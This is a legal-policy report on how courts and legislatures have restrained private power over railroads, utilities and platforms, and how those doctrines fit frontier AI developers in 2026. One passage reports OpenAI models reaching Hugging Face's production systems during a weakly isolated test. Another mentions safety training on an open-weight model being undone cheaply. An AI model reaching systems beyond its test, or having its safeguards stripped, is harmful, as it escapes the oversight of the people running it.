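# How Law Has Answered Private Power Built on New Technology, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI

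## Public power, private power and what frontier AI changes

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and decides who may use them and on what terms. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people use such models, and Anthropic says US national security agencies use its models for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Companies that ran railroads, telephone networks and internet platforms also controlled something that the public and the state had come to need. Courts and legislatures responded with duties to serve, competition law, regulatory agencies and limits on what government may demand. These tools vary in how well they work on a company whose product is a trained model.

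### Which law restrains whom

In the United States, one body of law restrains governments and another restrains companies. *The State Action Principle and Its Critics* (BeVier and Harrison, 2010) says that almost all of the Constitution's provisions apply to governments and not directly to private people. This is true even though the state's coercive power backs private rights. With one exception, constitutional rights apply only to conduct that the law attributes to government, which lawyers call "state action". The Supreme Court said in 1948 that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection and fair procedure, "erects no shield against merely private conduct" (quoted in *Fourteenth Amendment*, 2022, part of the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary). The exception is the Thirteenth Amendment, which outlaws slavery whoever practises it.

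The line between public and private power can look arbitrary to the person affected. *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private body that ran public-access cable channels, which exist so that members of the public can broadcast. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not apply to that body. The National League of Cities' *1st Amendment Doesn't Apply to Private Entities Operating Public Access Channels* (2019) explains that it could therefore ban speakers for the content of their speech, which a government running the same channels could not do.

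Companies answer instead to statutes, contracts and the common-law rules, made by judges, that let people recover for harms such as negligence and defamation. *State Action Doctrine*, a short overview, gives the usual justification: a constitution creates and limits a government, which can then control private parties through ordinary law. For example, the Fourteenth Amendment alone did not stop a privately owned motel from turning away Black guests, so Congress used its power to regulate commerce to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which did. This arrangement leaves gaps wherever a legislature has not acted. Contracts fill few of those gaps for ordinary users of an AI model, because the developer writes the terms.

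### Who can bring a case

A rule has little effect until someone enforces it, and federal courts do not act on their own initiative. They hear only real disputes, and a plaintiff must have standing, which requires an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant likely caused the injury and that a court order would likely redress it.

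The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how much of a case this requirement can remove. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. According to National Review, the dealership's credit check with TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, produced an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of people who threaten national security. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue over the company's careless matching, because TransUnion had sent misleading reports on them to other businesses, which the majority thought close enough to defamation. The other 6,332 could not, because the majority saw each of them as like the subject of a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

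Congress had given all of them a right to sue. Five justices held that this right was not enough, because Congress cannot turn a harmless breach of a statute into an injury by declaring it one. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that people should be able to sue whenever a company violates an individual right that Congress created. Justice Kagan also dissented. She thought a concrete injury was necessary but expected her approach to reach the same result as Thomas's in nearly every case (Howe, 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*).

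In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had no standing to challenge the agency's relaxed rules on mifepristone, a drug they neither prescribed nor used. An organisation cannot acquire standing by spending money to oppose a policy. The possibility that nobody else could sue did not give them standing either, and the Court said that some issues may belong to the political process.

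Both rulings bear on AI harms that stay hidden or that affect many people slightly. If a chatbot company wrongly labels a user a fraud risk in an internal file and tells no one, that user is in much the same position as the 6,332. A safety organisation that thinks a regulator has been too lenient with a developer is in the position of the doctors. But a person who faces an imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction before the harm happens, state courts apply their own standing rules, and government enforcers can sue without having suffered a consumer's injury. The *TransUnion* majority wanted the executive branch to choose which violations to pursue. That is less reassuring when the executive branch is also the developer's customer, or its opponent in a contract dispute.

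### Three relations that technology can change

A company can govern the public through a service that people depend on. The channel operator in *Halleck* did this on a small scale when it decided who could broadcast. Constitutional rights mostly do not apply against such a company, so a person who wants to challenge its decisions needs a statute, a contract or a common-law claim.

A government can act on people through private technology. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The directive was a Commerce Department letter requiring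 an export licence. Under its legal theory, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel, giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Only Anthropic received the letter, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries had neither warning nor any contractual remedy.

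A private company that supplies technology to a government may also hold leverage over that government, while the government holds leverage over the company. The clearest case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025), which MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* summarises. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

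Whether AI is moving power toward companies or governments depends largely on which relationship one examines. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, argues that AI is shifting economic and increasingly political power from governments to companies. It compares the technology giants with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Part of its evidence is that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. The June 2026 episode does not fit this account well, since Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude nearly the opposite, that access to frontier models is a privilege the producing state grants and can withdraw within days. The two accounts can both be right because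 they concern different parties. Developers have gained power over their users and over agencies that rely on them, but not much ability, at least in the short run, to resist an order from their home government.

### Where a developer's power sits

A developer that hosts a model and serves it to customers over the internet has several kinds of power over how the model is used. Training shapes what the model will do and what it will refuse. The usage policy sets contract terms on what customers may not use the model for. A developer can use either control without the other. Anthropic trains Claude on a set of written principles that it calls a constitution, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department of War. The limits in dispute there were contract terms.

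The developer can also watch what customers do. With Fable 5, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The developer also sets the price and chooses its customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely but tightly limited access to the stronger Mythos 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), and the company says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The developer can also change the service or withdraw it. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, some routine tasks that customers sent to it, including coding and debugging, went to another model, Opus 4.8, instead, as RANE (2026) reported.

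Much of this power depends on whose computers run the model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it.

| Point of control | Developer hosts the model | Customer runs it on its own systems | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model's behaviour | Continuing | Ends at delivery | Ends at release, and others can undo it |
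| Usage policy | Contract, with cut-off as a sanction | Contract alone | Terms on paper, against users the developer may never identify |
| Monitoring | Yes | Only what the customer shares | None |
| Access and price | Yes | Until delivery, and for later versions | None over released copies |
| Updates and withdrawal | Yes | Can withhold new versions, cannot reach the old one | None over released copies |

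The best evidence on customer-run systems is what Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it has no visibility into a model once the Department of War has deployed it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic said in the same filing that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks. The company had a strong incentive to say this because the government was accusing it of being a security risk. The claim is still plausible for a network that its owner has cut off from the internet, and the department can test a model before using it.

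Developers give up more control when they publish a model's weights. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a hosting developer can do, from limiting a customer's rate of use to investigating abuse and discontinuing the model, and find that it loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Safety training is a weak safeguard too. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. But publishing the weights also lets outsiders audit a model, adapt it to neglected languages and depend less on a handful of companies.

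A government can escape a supplier's conditions by running an open-weight model itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that an agency can run gpt-oss on isolated classified systems with no usage policy to negotiate, so a conflict like Anthropic's never arises. According to OpenAI's help page, the models do come with a usage policy, but a developer that cannot monitor use has little power to enforce one. The agency may have to accept a less capable model. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in a simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards disabled, Woodward and Rogoyski report.

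### Four questions for an old legal answer

Older remedies were designed around particular facts. Those for railroads, for example, relied on there being an owner, a rate and a shipper who had paid too much. Whether a remedy carries over to frontier AI depends largely on whether the facts that made it work are still present. This report uses four questions to check for those facts, and later sections raise a question only where its answer affects the conclusion.

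1. Is there an identifiable party in control? For a hosted model, there is the developer. With public weights the answer gets weaker, because users modify and re-upload copies, and accountability thins out at each step, as Toh and Jain observe. A model that acts unexpectedly does not remove the responsible party. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that people had chosen to reduce the safeguards and had failed to isolate the test.

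2. Can a court verify the conduct? Judges can read a contract or a price list. They will find it much harder to establish why a model refused a request, or whether a company can reach into a classified network, and may have to rely on a party's own account. Testing the model helps only if it is still the same model. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of a released model tells little about modified copies, and a hosted model can change between the injury and the hearing.

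3. Does someone have the right to sue? A claimant needs a concrete injury and also a law that turns the injury into a claim. The 6,332 people in *TransUnion* had a statute and no injury that the Court would recognise. Foreign businesses that lost Fable 5 had the reverse problem, a real loss with no contractual remedy.

4. Can a remedy arrive in time to matter? Ten years passed between Ramirez's visit to the dealership and the Supreme Court's decision, which then sent the case back to the lower courts. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter and got it back 19 days later, after the department lifted its controls, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and RANE reported. A preliminary injunction, which freezes the situation until a court can decide the case, may sometimes come quickly enough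 for a dispute of that kind. For published weights even a fast order comes too late, because nobody can recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes plain.

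## When constitutional rights bind a private company

If a developer cuts someone off from its models, that person can invoke the US Constitution only by persuading a court to treat the developer's conduct as the government's. Courts have done so when a company did a job that had always belonged to government, when government compelled the company to act, or when the two were too entangled to separate sensibly. The law review article *Lights, Camera, State Action* calls the case law piecemeal. The cases are easiest to follow in roughly the order in which the Supreme Court decided them.

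In 1875 Congress entitled everyone, regardless of race, to the equal use of inns, theatres and public transport. The Supreme Court struck those provisions down by eight votes to one in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, because it read the Fourteenth Amendment as letting Congress correct wrongs by states but not by private parties. Justice Harlan, in dissent, thought that railroads and inns were agents of the state because they did public work under public licence and owed duties to everyone who came. The majority's rule is still the law, but in 1946 the Court returned to Harlan's idea that a business can take on public obligations through what it does.

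### A town with one owner

The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, including its houses, streets, sewers and block of shops. The company paid the deputy sheriff who policed the town. The federal government ran a post office from one of the shops, and anyone could drive in from a public highway thirty feet away. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when she learned that she needed a permit and would not get one. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and Alabama convicted her under a statute against staying on someone's premises after a warning.

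In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to three to reverse Grace Marsh's trespass conviction for distributing religious literature in Chickasaw, a company-owned town. Justice Black reasoned that an ordinary municipality could not have banned the literature from its streets. Nor could the people of Chickasaw have given a town government that power if together they had owned all the houses, shops and sidewalks. Alabama's case therefore rested on the fact that a single company held the title, which Black did not consider decisive. Owners of bridges, ferries and railroads already had less freedom than a farmer has on his farm, because they ran those facilities for the public. The more an owner opened up property to general use for its own advantage, the more the users' rights limited the owner's. Black then weighed the company's property rights against freedom of press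 and religion, which he said held a "preferred position", and pointed out that residents of company towns needed uncensored information as much as any other citizens.

Justice Reed complained in his *Marsh* dissent that people could now stay on private land against the owner's will, so long as the owner objected only to their spreading their religious views. The majority's reasoning depended little on the town's municipal services, such as sewers, and a shopping mall also invites the public in for its owner's advantage. Company towns were once common. In 1922–23, about half of America's bituminous coal miners lived in company-owned houses, as did almost 80 per cent of those in West Virginia. As such towns disappeared, litigants looked for other places that resembled them. In *Amalgamated Food Employees v. Logan Valley Plaza* (1968), the Court applied *Marsh* to a shopping centre where a union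 wanted to picket a supermarket. Justice Black, who had written the *Marsh* opinion, dissented. He thought it covered only property that had taken on all the features of a town.

### How the public function test narrowed

The Court adopted Black's narrow reading within eight years. In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972) it let a mall exclude people handing out leaflets. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), which involved strikers picketing one of their employer's shops in a mall, it abandoned *Logan Valley* altogether.

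*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) is closer to the situation of someone who relies on an AI model, because it concerned dependence on a service. An electricity company cut off Catherine Jackson for unpaid bills, and she argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The company was heavily regulated and had at least a partial monopoly in its area. The Court held that neither fact made it a state actor and that supplying electricity was not a power reserved to the state. A customer who can choose between Claude and ChatGPT has an even weaker claim to constitutional procedure than a household with only one electricity supplier.

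The present wording of the test comes from *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a private operator of public-access television channels. The operator had suspended two producers who made a film about its alleged neglect of East Harlem and later quarrelled with its staff. New York City had chosen the operator, and state rules required the operator to give out airtime free and first come, first served. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a private body performs a public function only if government has traditionally and exclusively performed that function. It is not enough that government once performed it, or still does, or that the public benefits. Running elections or a company town qualifies, but running nursing homes, providing special education, supplying electricity and defending poor people accused of crimes do not. Hosting speech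 does not qualify either, because private businesses also do it, as when grocery stores put up noticeboards and comedy clubs hold open-mic nights.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had decided a different case from the one before it. In her view, the city had secured the channels for the public and appointed an agent to run them, and the agent took on the city's duties by accepting the job.

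*Prager University v. Google LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the test to YouTube. PragerU, a conservative media organisation, objected that YouTube had hidden several dozen of its videos from people who switch on a filter for mature content. It relied on Black's sentence about owners who open their property to the public. The judges answered that later cases had confined *Marsh* to owners exercising the full range of municipal powers, and that YouTube's reach, with more than 1.3 billion users, did not change the analysis. They also gave no weight to a YouTube executive's statement to Congress that the platform was neutral, because a company cannot opt into the First Amendment by calling itself a public forum.

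A developer that serves the general public does not come close to meeting this test. No government has traditionally run general-purpose AI models, let alone exclusively, and that history would not change if the models became indispensable.

### Compulsion, entanglement and contracting out

A company's decision can also count as the state's if the state made the company take it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients challenged nursing homes' decisions to transfer or discharge them. The state had devised a form on which doctors certified medical need, but the doctors reached their own judgments, and the Court found no state action. Under this test, the government must have coerced the private party or encouraged it so strongly that the law treats the choice as the government's own, and approval alone is not enough.

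The June 2026 directive to Anthropic shows how fine a distinction this test can require. The government ordered the exclusion of foreign nationals and so was responsible for it, but the order did not cover the Americans who also lost access to Fable 5. An American user would have to argue that the order compelled their exclusion too, because Anthropic had no other practical way to comply. That argument seems fair, but the claim would be against the Commerce Department, and Anthropic would not become liable by obeying. Informal government pressure on a company raises the same question, with less written evidence of compulsion.

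Entanglement depends on how closely officials and the private party work together. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) contrasts *Blum* with *Brentwood Academy* (2001), in which the Court held that the Constitution applied to a private association that regulated school sport in Tennessee. Most of the association's members were public schools, and public school officials did nearly all of its work. A licence, a subsidy, a government contract or a state-granted monopoly is not enough. Kavanaugh wrote in *Halleck* that if it were, a large share of American businesses would become state actors.

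A firmer rule applies to contractors who take over a duty that the Constitution imposes on the government. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor treated inmates under contract with a North Carolina prison. The Eighth Amendment obliged the state to provide medical care to its prisoners, and the injured prisoner could not go to another doctor. The Court held unanimously that the doctor acted for the state, because hiring a contractor does not relieve the state of its duty. *Halleck* left that rule in place. Kavanaugh distinguished *West* in a footnote because no government has a constitutional obligation to run public-access television.

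An official's use of a private company's service can also be state action. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, deleted a resident's critical comments about the pandemic from his Facebook page and blocked the resident, Kevin Lindke. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that such conduct is state action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use it in the relevant posts. The Court did not consider whether Facebook itself was a state actor. Presumably, if a mayor put a commercial chatbot on the city's website and instructed it to ignore critics, the mayor might violate the First Amendment, but the developer would not become a state actor.

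### The same model in two jobs

Suppose a model refuses to help a private user write a political pamphlet. Later a state agency buys the same model to decide whether a disabled woman keeps her benefits, and the model decides against her.

The refusal is not state action under any of the tests. Drafting pamphlets has never been an exclusive government function. No official ordered the refusal or took part in it, and the developer's contracts with the Department of War do not make its other dealings state action. *West* does not help the user, because the state has no duty to write pamphlets for anyone. Even if a judge were willing to call the developer a state actor, the claim would face another difficulty. The company in Grace Marsh's case stopped her from speaking, whereas this user can still write the pamphlet and is asking the company to supply the words. The First Amendment does not generally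 require even a government to supply them, though a government that offered such a service to everyone could hardly withhold it from one political side.

The benefits decision is different because the agency is part of the state, whoever made its software. The woman can demand fair procedure from the agency without passing any of these tests. She needs them only if she also wants to hold the company liable, usually under Section 1983, the federal statute for suing those who violate constitutional rights "under color of" state law.

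Crawford and Schultz think the public function argument could be quite strong, since assessing eligibility for public benefits is government work. *Halleck* makes that doubtful, because the Court lists administering insurance payments among the functions that do not count. Compulsion depends on who set the criteria. If the state dictated them and supplied the data, the outcome looks like the state's own. If it bought a model and deferred to its output, the case looks more like *Blum*, where the doctors decided. To show entanglement, she would need evidence that company staff and officials built or ran the system together.

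*West* probably gives her the best argument. A state doesn't have to offer disability benefits, but once it creates an entitlement to them, the Constitution requires it to follow fair procedures before taking them away. She also can't take her claim to another agency, just as the prisoner in *West* couldn't choose another doctor.

One federal trial court has accepted a claim of this kind at an early stage. Michigan used an automated system to look for fraud among people on unemployment benefits. Some of those wrongly accused sued three firms that had allegedly designed, implemented or maintained the system. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, as Crawford and Schultz recount, the court held that the firms had acted under color of state law by working alongside officials on a defective system. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must take the complaint's allegations as true,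 so the decision suggests that such a suit can go forward but is weaker evidence that it can succeed.

Those firms also supplied a system for one particular government task. Crawford and Schultz distinguish a vendor that sells a tool, such as a scalpel for a prison hospital, from a vendor whose system supplies the judgment. They add in a footnote that their public function argument would not cover general-purpose AI. On that view, a frontier developer that licenses a model is selling a tool, and the contractor that turns the model into a benefits examiner is supplying the judgment. The distinction was easier to apply in 2019, when such systems took years to build. Someone can now set up a general model to do the examining with a few pages of instructions, but whoever writes and tests those instructions for the agency is still the more likely defendant.

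If the agency had been federal, her case against the company would be weaker. Section 1983 does not cover action under federal law, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue private federal contractors for damages over constitutional violations.

### The German alternative

German courts can apply constitutional rights to a private dispute without first deciding that one of the parties is the state. Lawyers call this horizontal effect. It goes back to a case that began in September 1950, when Erich Lüth, head of Hamburg's press office, urged distributors and cinema owners to shun Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic film *Jud Süss* under the Nazis. Lüth then called publicly for a boycott. Two film companies won a court order to stop him under a Civil Code provision against harming others in ways that offend good morals.

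The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958), known as the *Lüth* judgment, set that order aside. The court held that basic rights are mainly a defence against the state but also express a system of values for the entire legal order. Judges must therefore interpret private law in light of those values, especially where a statute uses an open-ended standard such as good morals. A judge who fails to do so violates the constitution as a public official. The court thus rejected both the view that basic rights constrain only the state and the view that they bind everybody directly.

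American law has had a similar idea since 1948, when the Supreme Court held in *Shelley v. Kraemer* that a racist covenant between homeowners was private conduct, but that a court order enforcing it was state action. Judges have seldom extended this reasoning, because almost any private dispute can end in a court order.

In *Lüth*, the Federal Constitutional Court protected a speaker from a lawsuit. It later used the same doctrine to limit a private body's power to exclude people. In 2006 a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter attended a match in Duisburg that ended in violence. Police held him with about fifty others, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The Duisburg club, acting for all the Bundesliga clubs, banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. After prosecutors dropped the case, the club kept the ban in place without hearing his side.

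The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018), or Stadium Ban decision, limits the freedom of private parties to choose whom they deal with when an organiser opens an event to a large audience without selecting who may attend, and exclusion considerably affects a person's ability to take part in social life. Such an organiser needs a factual reason to exclude someone. It must make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, normally hear the person before imposing the ban, and give reasons on request, but it does not have to prove a crime. The judges added that a monopoly or a position of structural advantage might create similar duties. The banned supporter lost, almost ten years after his ban had ended, because he had knowingly kept company with a violent group and had been able to answer the allegations in court, though only after the ban was imposed.

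Courts can act faster through interim relief. In January 2019 a right-wing party shared an article about asylum seekers on Facebook, which classed it as hate speech. Facebook stopped the party from posting for 30 days and, after the party objected, disabled its profile. The lower courts refused to intervene. On 22 May, days before the European elections, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ordered Facebook to restore access until the elections were over. It weighed the two possible mistakes and concluded that wrongly silencing a party just before a vote, on a service with more than 30 million monthly users in Germany, would do clearly more harm than wrongly reinstating it for a few days. The court did not find that Facebook had acted unlawfully, and it left open how far equality duties bind social networks.

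Germany's highest civil court answered part of the open question in July 2021. It held that Facebook could set and enforce rules stricter than the criminal law, but had to tell users when it removed a post, warn them before blocking their account, and give them reasons and a chance to respond.

A dominant company in Germany may therefore need facts and a fair procedure to justify excluding someone, though it keeps wide freedom to set its own rules. The US Constitution does not require it to justify the exclusion. For chatbots, the German approach would most help a person whose account a dominant developer had closed on suspicion of misuse. It would do much less for a user who dislikes what the model refuses to discuss, because those refusals apply to every user.

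### Should companies that govern answer to the Constitution?

Critics say the American position protects whoever owns the place where people speak. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* argues that free speech law now strongly protects owners who use their property for expression, but only weakly protects people who must speak on property they do not own. Inequalities of wealth then decide who takes part in public life. Woods (2023) attributes recent troubles in speech, privacy and anti-discrimination law to large platforms, which strain a distinction between public and private on which much of American law depends. Edgar, in *The “Traditional State Function” Doctrine*, infers from courts and commentators that the public function test is meant to secure access to essential services, protect people's expectations of certain providers and keep firms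 with market power from harming consumers. The test serves those aims badly, since *Jackson* left a monopoly electricity supplier outside it.

Defenders of the narrow doctrine reply that companies and their owners have liberties too. Kavanaugh wrote that if the producers had won in *Halleck*, anyone who opened private property for speech would have to admit everyone or close it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, asks where a wider doctrine would stop. If the constitutional limits on the state also bound anyone who received public money, a tenant in subsidised housing might be unable to throw out a guest over the guest's opinions.

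This is a good argument against judges imposing constitutional duties on companies wholesale, but a poor one against legislation, which can apply to a dominant firm and leave the tenant alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a categorical First Amendment right to control speech on one's property, so legislatures have some room to regulate, within limits set by companies' own speech rights.

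Political support for either side is unstable. *First Amendment Inversion* (Tebbe, 2026) shows that American conservatives used to defend a strict line between public and private power, while liberals used to question it. Disputes over social media then led many on each side to adopt the other's arguments. Tebbe expects more such reversals. Anyone who wants a broader doctrine to restrain a company they distrust should expect their opponents to use it too.

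### Rules for models as private lawmaking

AI developers now write long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents influence what a model will explain about weapons or suicide and how it handles contested political questions. Hundreds of millions of people use these models but had no vote on the documents. In 2018, the legal scholar Kate Klonick had already described social media companies as "new governors" because they wrote detailed rules for speech, revised them and trained staff to apply them.

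In one respect, a model's rules are harder to challenge than a platform's. YouTube told PragerU which videos it had restricted, and PragerU could appeal to a human reviewer. A chatbot user receives an answer that training has already shaped, often with no sign that any rule affected it, and there may be no separate decision to appeal.

The comparison with legislation has limits. A user can switch to another developer's model, or run one with public weights, more easily than a citizen can leave a legal system, though this difference matters less if the leading developers adopt similar rules. A developer can also exempt a favoured customer, as Anthropic did with the Department of War. And training does not guarantee that a model will follow the written rules.

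None of this changes the result under current American doctrine, in which the number of people affected is not part of the test. The result would change if government dictated the rules, because a refusal that officials compelled would be state action. Treating the developer as the state would also create a problem that critics of *Halleck* seldom had to consider. The First Amendment bars government from suppressing most hateful speech and much dangerous but lawful information. A developer under the same restraint might have to defend in court its instructions to a model not to write racist propaganda or coach a teenager in extreme dieting.

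Procedural duties on the German model avoid most of that problem. A legislature could require developers to publish their rules, give reasons when they close an account and let a person contest the closure, without deciding what a model must produce on request. In the United States that would take a statute, and companies would still decide the content of the rules. Developers can choose to involve the public in the drafting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model, and trained an experimental version of Claude on the result. The company had no obligation to ask them or to adopt what they chose.

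## Duties to serve everyone, from railroads to broadband

The electricity company that cut off Catherine Jackson was not bound by the Constitution, but it was accountable to a state utility commission. Common carrier law and public utility regulation both impose duties on private companies without treating them as the state. A common carrier, of which railroads are the standard example, must by law serve all customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Public utility regulation places similar duties on suppliers of electricity, water and telephone service, and usually controls their prices as well.

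### The duties and the price

A carrier must serve anyone who asks and can pay, up to its capacity. It may not discriminate unjustly, so two people who send the same goods over the same route in the same conditions should pay the same. Its charges must be reasonable, and statutes usually require it to publish them. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to post their rates in large type in two conspicuous places in every depot. Railroads had to give ten days' notice of an increase and three days' notice of a cut, and had to charge exactly the posted rate. Congress banned charging less than the posted rate because a secret discount for a large shipper puts its smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

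*Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024) explains that a customer whom a carrier wrongly turns away can sue for damages at common law. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and helps one customer at a time. Legislatures therefore began to set maximum prices themselves or create commissions that could.

A commission usually starts from what the company needs to earn:

*permitted revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)*

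Suppose a small railroad has $10 million invested in track and trains. Each year it spends $1.9 million on wages, coal and repairs, and its equipment loses $500,000 in value. If the commission permits a 6 per cent return, the owners may earn $600,000, which brings the permitted revenue to $3 million. If the railroad expects to carry 20 million hundredweight (units of 100 pounds) of freight, it may charge an average of 15 cents per hundredweight.

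Companies and customers can dispute every number in this sum. If the owners persuade the commission that their capital is worth $15 million, the rate rises to 16.5 cents even though the trains run as before. A company that earns a percentage on its capital also has a reason to build more than it needs. The commission cannot choose a very low figure, because courts since the 1890s have struck down rates that deny the owners a fair return.

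### Grain elevators and the right to cap prices

Before any of this could work, courts had to accept that government may limit a private company's prices. The leading case came from Chicago, where grain from seven or eight western states passed through steam-powered warehouses called elevators on its way to the Atlantic coast. Each elevator held between 300,000 and a million bushels. The operators mixed different owners' grain together and issued receipts for a quantity, so customers had to trust them. An American Heritage history of the business calls that trust "quite unjustified" and traces fraud charges against one firm, Munn & Scott, back to 1861.

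Illinois capped storage charges in 1871. Ira Munn objected that the cap deprived him of property without due process, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Waite relied on a seventeenth-century treatise by Lord Hale, an English judge, who had written that the owner of the only wharf in a port could charge no more than reasonable fees. Hale described such property as "affected with a public interest". Waite concluded that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control as long as they continue that use.

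Fourteen warehouses served this trade, so Munn was not a monopolist in the ordinary sense. But nine firms controlled them all, and the operators agreed on prices and published them in the newspapers every January. Ruling sixteen years after the first fraud charges, Waite thought this could amount to a "virtual" monopoly over a route that the grain had to take. He was not troubled that nobody could find an earlier statute quite like this one, because the business was new and had grown quickly, and Illinois was applying an old principle to it.

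### Nineteen years to a working railroad law

Customers had a different grievance against railroads, which sometimes charged more for a shorter trip than a longer one. On the same day, the Wabash company charged one customer $39 to send 26,000 pounds of goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and agreed to charge another $65 for a carload from Gilman, at a rate two-thirds higher. Peoria was 86 miles farther from New York, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Wabash, St. Louis And Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*. Railroads competed for long-distance traffic, sometimes charging less than it cost them, and made up the difference from customers on shorter routes, according to Oxford University Press's teaching notes on the case.

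Illinois had banned this practice, but in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (October 1886), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not apply such a ban to a journey that ended in New York, because the Constitution leaves commerce between states to Congress. The decision left *Munn* in place, and the Court later relied on *Munn* to uphold a New York law that limited elevator charges to five-eighths of a cent a bushel. But when *Wabash* was decided, no federal law covered the interstate traffic that states could no longer regulate.

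About three months later, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act. It required reasonable rates, banned undue preferences, and in most cases barred railroads from charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules. The commission could condemn an unreasonable rate, but the act did not expressly let it set a new one.

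In May 1894 the commission found that a group of railroads was charging too much for freight from Chicago and Cincinnati to the South. It ordered them to keep to maximum rates, such as 60 cents per hundredweight for first-class freight from Cincinnati to Chattanooga. The railroads did not comply, so the commission had to sue. Its lawyers argued that it could not stop an unreasonable charge without naming a reasonable one. They said an order simply to be reasonable would be little more than "a moral lecture", because a railroad that was overcharging by 20 cents might cut its rate by only five.

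The commission lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* (May 1897). Justice Brewer held that deciding whether a past charge was reasonable is a judicial act, while setting future charges is a legislative one, and that Congress could delegate so large a power only in plain words. He quoted many statutes in which states had given their own commissions that power.

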